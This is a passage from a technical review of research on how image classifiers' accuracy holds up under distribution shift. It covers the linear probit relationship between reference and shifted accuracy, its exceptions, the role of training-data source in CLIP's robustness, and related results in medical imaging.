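
Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty t, each classifier has a single skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy satisfies

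probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

This is a linear function of s. On two test sets, both probits are linear in the same s, so they are also linear in each other:

probit(acc₂) = u·probit(acc₁) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The slope and the offset depend only on the two test sets, so better training raises s and moves the classifier along the line. Recht and colleagues meant this as an illustration. Real classifiers could easily have several skills that improve at different rates, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

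### Does a larger training set lift a model above the line?

Taori and colleagues looked for models that did not fall on the line. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones trained on ImageNet, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on substantially more data.

R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line. For the standard models, R² was 1.00 (rounded) on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and 0.83 on one set of video frames.

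Most robustness interventions left models on or near the line for natural shifts. Training on extra data was the main exception, but it did not always move models off the line. The table shows effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 for models with high reference accuracy.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection | +2.1 points |
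| ResNeXt (several) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million images from JFT-300M | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million images from JFT-300M | −0.23 points |

Effective robustness does not rise with dataset size in these results. The full ImageNet collection has 14 million images, far fewer than the Instagram set, yet it gave the largest gain. The models in the last two rows both used JFT-300M but differ in effective robustness. Noisy Student combines ImageNet's labels with unlabelled JFT images, whereas the ResNet-101 learned from JFT's own error-prone labels. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of labels may matter, but the two models also differ in architecture, so this comparison can't confirm that.

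The differences are also small. A score of −0.23 is indistinguishable from zero on a test set of 10,000 images, and the positive scores are not far beyond sampling error. Training the EfficientNet on hundreds of times as much data reduced its accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, some models trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, though again others did not benefit. A model's distance from the line can therefore vary widely between shifted test sets.

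To vary the training set's size without changing its source, Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet that were 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times smaller. The smallest had about 40,000 images. Accuracy fell as the subsets shrank, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not change. They then cut the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125, and tested every model on the 125 classes that all the training sets shared. This also changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

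None of these training sets was larger than ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues left open the possibility that extra images add robustness only once reference accuracy is close to its ceiling. Their experiment also didn't test additional images from a different source, which later work found can move models off the line.

### Three thousand models and three sweeps

Miller and colleagues tested the line much more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations, some of them on checkpoints saved during training. The models included neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture based on the most similar training pictures. The table gives R² on probit axes for each pair of datasets.

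| Trained on | Tested on | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New pictures, same procedure | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | New pictures, same procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pictures from another benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
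| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, shifted | Lighting and texture of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | FMoW, shifted | Later satellite images, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, after ImageNet | iWildCam, shifted | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
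| iWildCam, from scratch | iWildCam, shifted | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The line fits nearly all of them very well. It fits the wildlife photographs less well, accounting for only about half of the variation among networks trained on them from scratch.

Older theory gives no reason to expect such a tight relationship. Its standard result limits the gap between the two accuracies to some distance d between the two distributions:

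|acc₁ − acc₂| ≤ d

If models lose 12 points on the shifted set, d must be at least 12 points. For a model with 75% reference accuracy, the bound allows any accuracy from 63% to 87% on the shifted set. The observed models' accuracies fall in a narrow band within that range.

Three experiments on CIFAR-10 bear directly on dataset size. Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on the original test set with accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 while changing one aspect of training at a time:

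- They varied hyperparameters that control the size of the model, its regularization (penalties and other devices against overfitting) and the optimization algorithm.
- They tested each network after every epoch of training.
- They trained on random subsets with 1% to 80% of the training images, or roughly 500 to 40,000 pictures.

In all three sweeps, the models fell on the line from the main experiment, with an R² of 0.99. Networks that were stopped early, badly tuned or trained on too few images had low accuracy on both test sets, but the relationship between the two scores was the same as for good models. The team repeated the sweeps with CINIC-10, artificial fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images, and got the same result.

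Models can deviate slightly from the line even when R² is 0.99, because their accuracies cover a wide range. If the probits of shifted accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical deviation from the line is 0.05, or about two percentage points for a model with 50% or 60% accuracy. That is as large as the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues measured on ImageNet-V2 for models with extra data. The sweeps rule out a large effect of dataset size on robustness, but R² alone can't rule out an effect of one or two points.

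For shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues make a stricter conjecture that accuracy on the shifted test set stays within one percentage point of the line for every model trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the original training set. They present their experiments as evidence for this, not proof.

The restriction to the original training set is necessary. Networks trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual line, but networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning fell on a different line, where accuracy on the two test sets was closer to equal. On the wildlife photographs, even fine-tuned networks fell on a different line.

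### What a gain in reference accuracy is worth

An invented line with a slope of 0.9 and an offset of −0.5 shows how much a gain on the reference set adds on new images:

probit(shifted) = 0.9·probit(reference) − 0.5

The table applies it to five reference accuracies.

| Reference accuracy | Its probit | Probit from the line | Shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.50 | 30.9% | 19.1 points |
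| 60% | 0.25 | −0.27 | 39.3% | 20.7 points |
| 70% | 0.52 | −0.03 | 48.9% | 21.1 points |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.26 | 60.2% | 19.8 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 74.3% | 15.7 points |

If more training data raises reference accuracy from 70% to 80%, shifted accuracy rises from about 49% to 60%. Effective robustness is zero throughout the table, while the raw drop from reference to shifted accuracy first grows and then shrinks.

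That gain requires reference error to fall from 30% to 20%. Under a pure power law, this takes about 3.9 times as many training images if the scaling exponent b is 0.3, and about 58 times as many if b is 0.1.

Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier gains effective robustness but loses accuracy because it guesses at random on some pictures. If the 80% model from the table guessed among ten classes on half of all pictures, its reference accuracy would fall to 45% and its shifted accuracy to 35.1%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 27.0% for a model with 45% reference accuracy, so the model's effective robustness would be +8.1 points.

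### Larger datasets and shifted images

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that scale substantially improves robustness. Their result seems to contradict that of Taori and colleagues because the two groups measured different things.

The Google team trained networks on subsets of ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes. The subsets ranged from 1.28 million to 13 million images. For each size they tried five training lengths, from about 115 million to 1.1 billion samples seen, to separate the effect of more images from the effect of longer training. They then fine-tuned every network on the usual ImageNet classes.

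Moving from the smallest subset and shortest training to the full set and longest training reduced the error of a triple-width ResNet-101 on shifted test sets by 20% to 30%. The gains were smallest on frames from YouTube videos. Both more data and longer training were necessary. On every smaller subset, the longest training gave lower accuracy than a run less than half as long, probably because the network overfitted.

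On the invented line above, a model that goes from 70% to 80% reference accuracy reduces its shifted error from 51.1% to 39.8%, or by 22%, with no effective robustness. A model that simply moved up the line might therefore show a reduction of 20% to 30%. Djolonga and colleagues asked whether scale makes models better on shifted images, while Taori and colleagues asked whether it makes them better than their ImageNet accuracy predicts. Scale can improve accuracy on shifted images without raising it above that prediction.

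The remaining difference is that Djolonga and colleagues describe the gains on shifted images as disproportionate, with only marginal improvement on ImageNet itself. A line would produce part of this anyway, since in the table the step from 80% to 90% adds 14 points on the shifted set. But if the ImageNet gains were small enough, the larger models must have risen above the line. That would not contradict the subset experiments, because ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of images that the usual ImageNet training set lacks, so adding it changes the data source as well as the size. The reported error reductions don't show whether the models rose above the line, because the team did not measure them against a fitted baseline.

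A comparison of 39 models on 23 robustness scores fits the line well. It also tested whether a model's scores could identify which of 12 families the model belonged to. Once ImageNet accuracy was known, most robustness scores helped little with this.

To see what the larger models had learned, Djolonga and colleagues also cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto plain natural backgrounds, varying size, position and rotation to make about 611,000 test images. As the training set grew, accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes, and improved most for small objects. This is useful for badly framed pictures. But a more accurate model would probably have smaller gaps between easy and hard positions anyway, so the result isn't evidence of effective robustness.

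### Where the line fails

Camelyon17 contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that is not in the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found no precise line relating accuracy on the original hospitals to accuracy on the new one. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new one. This spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, and strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) only reduced it.

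Gaussian noise is a simpler exception. When Miller and colleagues added independent random values to the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values, and independent noise lacks this pattern. Their mathematical analysis suggested that noise with the same patterns as the pictures should produce a line, and when they generated such noise, R² rose to 0.93. Both versions were random noise on the same pictures, so the line evidently depends on the kind of noise.

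In these cases, reference accuracy is a poor guide to shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relationship can also reverse. Among models that had memorised training sets with many wrong labels, higher reference accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy.

One experiment trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below five or not. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, made some labels wrong, and trained each network until it reproduced every training label. In the shifted test set, colour predicted the label less reliably. Accuracy on the original and shifted test sets rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell.

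They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, in which the geographic region partly predicted the label. The correlation was negative among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels at a 50% noise rate. It was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker among networks that had not memorised all the noisy labels.

The explanation is that the features that really identify an object can't account for a wrong label. To reproduce the wrong label, a network has to rely on nuisance features, meaning details that are irrelevant to the task. This does limited damage on images from the same source, but a new source changes those details. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the shift overturns a correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

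Γ = n·(mγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

In this bound, n is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and m and M are lower and upper bounds on the weights it gives them. γ measures how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score the classifier gives any image before the shift. With the invented values m = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 2, the probability is at least 36% for 10 nuisance features, 80% for 20 and 99.5% for 50.

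More training data can lower accuracy under distribution shift when some labels are wrong. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, a larger training set contained more wrong labels in absolute terms, so the classifier used more of the irrelevant features. As the training set grew, accuracy rose on the reference distribution but fell on the shifted one. Without wrong labels, accuracy rose on both.

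This is the clearest known way for extra images from the same source to hurt performance on shifted data, but it happens only when the labels are noisy, the model memorises them, and the shift affects the details the model used to memorise them. Large web collections contain many wrong labels, but a network that sees each of hundreds of millions of images only a few times is unlikely to memorise all those labels. The risk is probably greater when a model trains for many epochs on a small, badly labelled dataset.

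### Newer tests of the line

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on image changes that gradually get stronger. Shifted and reference accuracy are still correlated, and larger models lose less accuracy. But with reference accuracy held constant, the correlation between model size and shifted accuracy is −0.358 for DeiT3, a family of vision transformers. Larger DeiT3 models therefore tended to have slightly lower shifted accuracy than their reference accuracy would suggest.

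*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found a much weaker relationship in a hyperparameter sweep on CIFAR-10, where models with similar reference accuracy could differ drastically on the shifted task. That task used different classes, whereas the 2019 to 2021 studies compared test sets with matching classes. When the researchers kept the classes and corrupted the images, reference accuracy was the strongest predictor, although it sometimes failed.

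Researchers still use the line for comparison. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, cite it as a reason to include a strong baseline based on accuracy on unaltered images. But the term "effective robustness" is now used less consistently. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), it means shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy. On the invented line, that ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.75 when reference accuracy goes from 70% to 80%, while effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it stays at zero.

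## 2022: the data source, more than its size, sets robustness

Nearly all models tested between 2019 and 2021 stayed on or near the line. The main exception was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its models lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models, and their drops were also unusually small on other natural shifts. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) calculated the average share of ImageNet accuracy that each model kept on natural shifts. A large CLIP model that scored 75.5% on ImageNet kept 94% of that accuracy, while a ResNet-34 that scored 73.3% kept only 42%.

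The reason was unclear because OpenAI had changed several things at once. CLIP learned from 400 million images, more than 300 times as many as in the usual ImageNet training set, and they came from a different source. Captions replaced class labels, and a contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes others apart, replaced the ordinary classification loss. CLIP also classified test images through text prompts. OpenAI had already found that the network's size and architecture made no difference to robustness, but any of the other changes could have been the cause.

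### ImageNet with its original captions

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations one at a time. For training set size, they cited subset experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, in which varying the amount of data changed accuracy but not effective robustness. This is the weakest step, because none of those training sets was close to 400 million images.

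To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and naturally written captions. ImageNet has no captions, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of the full collection lists their web addresses. They started with 14.2 million addresses and kept the Flickr photographs that were in both the usual 1,000 classes and the usual training set. They then collected each photograph's title, description and tags, and removed texts containing profanity.

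The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images. The class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of them, though the captions can be indirect. For example, one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night".

The team trained a CLIP model on these images and captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their class labels, using a ResNet-50 image network for both. They also trained on random subsets, which makes it possible to compare models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

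| Model | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The CLIP model's accuracy falls between the two classifiers' on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. The model does slightly worse than both on sketches and slightly better on ObjectNet, so captions gave no general advantage in robustness. Captions also made learning less efficient, because a classifier needed only about a third as many images to match the CLIP model on ImageNet.

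To test whether half a million captions were too few to learn much from language, Fang and colleagues froze the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and trained only a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 38.3%. Replacing every caption with a phrase like "a photo of a payphone" raised it to 50.5%, close to the classifier's 48.7%. Neither change improved effective robustness.

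They also ran the opposite experiment, removing nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images that does produce robust CLIP models. They started with a network trained on the images alone using SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had about the same effective robustness.

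For comparison, interpolating between the ImageNet-Captions subsets suggests that a classifier with 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet would average about 14% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The comparison is rough because the networks have different architectures, but YFCC images evidently gave much more robustness than ImageNet images, with or without CLIP training.

Contrastive training didn't explain the difference either. Several networks that learned from ImageNet with contrastive methods and no captions had little or no effective robustness. The team also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names, some with random words added. A few increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, much as random guessing does in Miller and colleagues' example.

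The remaining explanation was the source of the images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the greater diversity of its training images, but they did not measure diversity. They showed that training on images from one source produced more robust models than training on images from another, and the two sources differ in many ways besides diversity. They couldn't test OpenAI's training images directly because those are private.

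### Six sources and four shifted test sets

Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to six public sources. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on each, varying the number of images and epochs to get a line of results for each source.

| Dataset | Where the images came from | Image-text pairs | Where it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Stock image website | 15.5 million | ImageNet-Sketch; among the best three on ImageNet-R |
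| LAION (subset) | Web pages collected by Common Crawl | 15.5 million | Among the best three on ImageNet-R |
| YFCC (subset) | Flickr | 14.8 million | None |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 11.9 million | ObjectNet |
| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million | Among the best three on ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million | None |

Size does not explain the ranking. RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet even though three other sources are larger, and CC-12M did much better than YFCC on ImageNet-R despite having about two thirds as many images. Careful curation doesn't explain it either, since Wikipedia did not necessarily beat sources with very little filtering.

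The content of the images is a more likely explanation. Shutterstock sells many drawings and icons as well as photographs, which should help with sketches. RedCaps comes from forums that its makers chose because people mostly post photographs there, which should help with ObjectNet. This is a guess, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether a source's advantage disappeared when they removed particular kinds of images.

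All six sources gave the same line on ImageNet-V2. A researcher who used only this test set would conclude that the source doesn't affect robustness, so the paper recommends testing every candidate source on several shifted sets.

### Mixing sources gives intermediate robustness

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether mixing YFCC and LAION would produce a model with the strengths of both sources on different kinds of images. They trained on 15 million pairs, half from each source, and the mixture's line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone. As they changed the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one to the other.

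They then removed the limit and used all 30 million pairs. The models still fell between the two single-source lines, very close to the line for the half-sized mixture, so doubling the data didn't make up for the robustness lost by mixing sources. Models trained on a mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, were also less robust on every shifted set than models trained on the best single source for that set. Ordinary classifiers trained on mixtures of two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, behaved the same way, so the effect isn't specific to CLIP.

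A model with lower effective robustness can still be more accurate on shifted images. Suppose a LAION model and a mixture model both score 40% on ImageNet, but the LAION model scores 30% on sketches and the mixture model scores 25%. If twice as much data raises the mixture model to 48% on ImageNet, and its line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, it will score about 32% on sketches. That is higher than the LAION model's 30%, although a LAION model with 48% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 37%. A developer who has run out of LAION images may therefore still gain by adding YFCC. The same paper also measured how quickly accuracy rises with more data from each source.

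Mixtures also avoid the worst results. A developer who doesn't know what images a model will be used on may prefer intermediate robustness on every shifted set to high robustness on one and low robustness on another.

Researchers can predict a mixture's line without training on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues combined the class scores of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights, and the combined predictions fell on the line of a single model trained on equal parts of both. They also predicted the line for training on 15 million pairs from three sources by combining a model trained on 10 million pairs from YFCC and LAION with one trained on 5 million from CC-12M. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness by training one small model on that source.

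### Is ImageNet a fair reference?

All these comparisons measure effective robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy, although most of the models never trained on ImageNet. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues argue that this exaggerates CLIP's advantage. They built a second reference test set from YFCC, with labels based on class names in the captions. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the reference, but less robust when the YFCC test set was.

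The reversal has a simple cause. A model usually does worse on a reference set that doesn't match its training images. Its low reference score then leads the baseline to predict a low score on the shifted set, and the model beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two reference sets, one for each training source:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁·logit(acc₁) + w₂·logit(acc₂) + k

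Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, and w₁, w₂ and k are constants fitted to many models. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. The table shows the average for 14 CLIP models trained on LAION.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | +1.42 points | −0.03 points |
| ImageNet-R | +9.48 points | −0.65 points |
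| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.71 points | −1.10 points |
| ObjectNet | +4.24 points | +1.77 points |

The advantage nearly disappears. This is partly because these 14 models were among the 107 used to fit the plane, and fitting minimizes the errors on the models it includes. A fairer test used LAION-trained CLIP models from OpenCLIP, a public project, that were not used in the fit. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, although 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R. The plane also fits the models much better than the line does, raising R² on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982.

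Nguyen and colleagues had already defended using ImageNet as the reference. They argue that a model trained on a broad web collection has no obvious test set that matches its training data, so robustness should mean doing about equally well on two related test sets, as people do. By this definition, the reference doesn't have to match the training data.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. LAION models do well on LAION test images because they trained on that source, so including LAION accuracy in the prediction removes much of the effect that a comparison of sources is meant to measure. A developer choosing between two models with the same ImageNet accuracy would still get more sketches right with the LAION model. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that CLIP training makes a model robust to unfamiliar images in general, and Shi and colleagues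 agree with Fang and colleagues on this point.

The criticism also affects the ranking of the six sources. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, as did all of YFCC, so YFCC models may do better on the reference set and therefore look less robust than the others. Measuring this effect would require a reference set for each of the six sources. Shi and colleagues compared just two training sources at a time, and their method requires knowing what a model trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data isn't public.

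### Ordinary classifiers with less data

The meta-analysis by Feuer and colleagues reached a different conclusion about captions. They looked for models with at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet that kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural distribution shifts. Of more than two hundred models, only CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC qualified. All three are large networks trained on at least 400 million captioned images, so the comparison can't show which of these properties matter.

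Feuer, Joshi and Hegde then compared training methods on the same data. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (2022), they trained ordinary classifiers on captioned images, using any class name in the caption as the label. On LAION and CC-12M, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP models trained on the same source, but on YFCC they were always less robust. So the training method can matter, and which method is better depends on the source. This seems to conflict with the YFCC experiment of Fang and colleagues, in which a classifier was about as robust as CLIP. That classifier had first learned from all 14.8 million images without labels, which may explain the difference.

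In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked how few images a robust classifier needs. They chose 100 ImageNet classes and built JANuS, a collection of images of these classes from two labelled datasets, ImageNet and OpenImages, and from Flickr and LAION. The table shows results for ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on those 100 classes. Shifted accuracy is the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. A relative size of 1 is about 120,000 images.

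| Training images | Relative size | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus OpenImages | 2 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, plus LAION | 4 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 10 | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS | 10 | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS plus more YFCC images | 20 | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| Full ImageNet collection | 100 | 93.9% | 53.8% |

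The classifier trained on 2.4 million images reached 70.2% on shifted images, about the same as the 70.7% that the 2022 caption study reports for a CLIP model trained on 400 million.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that more data is the most reliable way to improve robustness, but their table supports a different reading, since nearly every step up to 70.2% also added images from another source. The full collection has ten times as much data as the 1,000-class ImageNet set, yet using it raised accuracy on shifted images by only 3.3 points. JANuS, at a tenth of the full collection's size, scored 11.7 points higher on shifted images despite lower reference accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all the JANuS images show the 100 tested classes, while ImageNet's images are spread over many more.

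These gains from combining sources are consistent with the mixing experiments. A mixture whose robustness falls between that of its two sources is still more robust than the worse source alone, and ImageNet is probably the least robust source here.

Architecture also matters more than the earlier work suggested. In the 2023 study, VOLO, a recent transformer, scored 55% on sketches and VGG-16, a network from 2014, scored 25.1%, although both were trained only on ImageNet. Part of this gap is expected, because VOLO is also more accurate on ordinary images.

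### Medical images in 2026

Hospitals provide a test of these ideas outside ImageNet. A model can learn to recognize a hospital's stains and scanner instead of the disease. Since Miller and colleagues found no reliable line for tissue images from a new hospital, pathology researchers often use other measures. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses the robustness index, which compares images that a model represents as similar. The index is high if such images tend to share a tissue or cancer type, and low if they tend to share a hospital. (A foundation model is a network trained on broad data, usually without labels, for later use on many tasks.)

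Larger training sets don't seem to help models much when tissue images differ in staining or scanning. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) compared how well published models judge which of these images are alike. Models trained on more than 100 million tiles (small squares cut from a slide) did about as well as models trained on far fewer. The paper suggests that the training objective is the more likely cause of failure.

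Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology models on altered images and on images deliberately unlike the training images. Larger networks were only slightly more robust, and the gains stopped at about 300 to 600 million parameters. The researchers credit the diversity of the pretraining data, but this is a conjecture because they measured parameter count and not diversity.

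Midnight-12k, the most robust model in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), counts against a simple version of the diversity explanation because it was trained only on TCGA, a public cancer collection. Its lead was particularly large on TCGA images, but it also led on images from elsewhere, with a median score of 0.60 compared with 0.37 for Virchow2, so familiarity with the test images can't fully explain its lead. The data source can't fully explain it either, because Phikon was also trained only on TCGA and did not match it. TCGA includes slides from many hospitals, so a model trained only on that collection still sees varied images.

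Captions may matter more in pathology than in the ImageNet experiments. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that the two models trained on both images and text carried less information about the hospital than any model trained on images alone. This is weak evidence for an effect of language, because there were only two such models and their training images may also differ from those of the other models.

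Robustness can also change after pretraining. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised every model's average robustness index, by 0.048 to 0.366. The models ended up with similar scores of around 0.9, which removed much of the difference left by pretraining.

In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 2.1 million three-dimensional radiology scans from 125 sources. They fine-tuned the models to outline organs and tumours on one dataset and tested them on another, using seven pairs of datasets. On the new datasets, the better pretrained model scored 74.9 and a network without pretraining scored 70.4, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct outline.

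Most of that gain is in general accuracy. The pretrained model kept 88.8% of its score when moved to a new dataset, compared with 87.4% for the model without pretraining, so pretraining improved results on familiar datasets nearly as much as on new ones. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues say they can't determine whether the gains come from the number of scans, their diversity, the combination of scan types or the curation. Separating these would require retraining the models with each factor varied, and the evaluations alone had already taken more than 50,000 GPU-hours.

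## 2022: why size and tuning cancel out of robustness but not accuracy

The ranking of the six web sources by effective robustness does not account for how much data each source needs to reach a given ImageNet accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues raised as a question for later work. Models trained on a source that gives less effective robustness might still gain absolute accuracy faster as the dataset grows, and a developer who could obtain enough images would then do better to collect from that source.

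### A first test with subsets

Nguyen and colleagues began to address the question by training a CLIP model on each of several random subsets of each source, ranging from 1 million to at most 15 million image-text pairs. They measured zero-shot error on ImageNet and the same four shifted sets, averaging over three random seeds (starting values for the random choices in an experiment).

Data efficiency differed considerably between sources, and the differences depended on the test set. LAION and CC-12M had similar effective robustness on all four shifted sets but behaved differently when the subsets were small. This suggests that robustness and data efficiency are separate properties of a source.

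The team plotted a curve for each source but didn't fit power laws, so the experiment doesn't give scaling exponents. The same plot appears in Thao Nguyen's dissertation, *Data as Foundation* (2026), with error on a logarithmic scale and the number of pairs apparently on a linear one. A power law is curved on such axes, so readers can't take its exponent from the slope.

The models were also weak. The ImageNet error axis is marked from 60% to 95%, so accuracy probably ranged from about 5% to 40%. Near the lower end, a model may not yet have reached the power-law region that Hestness and colleagues described. The Wikipedia curve also stops at 5 million pairs and the CC-12M curve at 9.6 million, so their overall slopes cover different ranges of training set size.

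### One recipe for every size

A larger problem is that the amount of training grew with the dataset. The standard recipe used 8 GPUs with a batch of 128 on each, so every step (one update of the weights) used 1,024 pairs. Each model trained for 16 epochs, so a model trained on D pairs took 16D/1,024, or D/64, steps.

| Training set size | Steps | Samples seen | 5,000 steps as a share of the run |
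|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,625 | 16 million | 32% |
| 5 million | 78,125 | 80 million | 6% |
| 15 million | 234,375 | 240 million | 2% |

The model with 15 times the data therefore also had 15 times the training. More epochs on the smaller subset would probably have produced some of the same gain. Zhai and colleagues' models kept improving until about 55 epochs on a 30-million-image subset, but they learned from labels, and CLIP may behave differently.

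Giving every model the same number of steps would not solve this, because a model that processed 240 million samples from a subset of 1 million would see each pair 240 times and probably overfit. The cleaner comparison is the tuned frontier, the curve through the best result at each size after a thorough hyperparameter search.

The last column of the table helps interpret the paper's description of its learning-rate schedule as cosine annealing "with 5,000 steps". Cosine annealing lowers the learning rate smoothly from its peak towards zero. If the whole schedule lasted 5,000 steps, learning would stop after about five passes through the smallest subset and a third of a pass through the largest, wasting most of the computation. The 5,000 steps are more likely to be the warm-up length.

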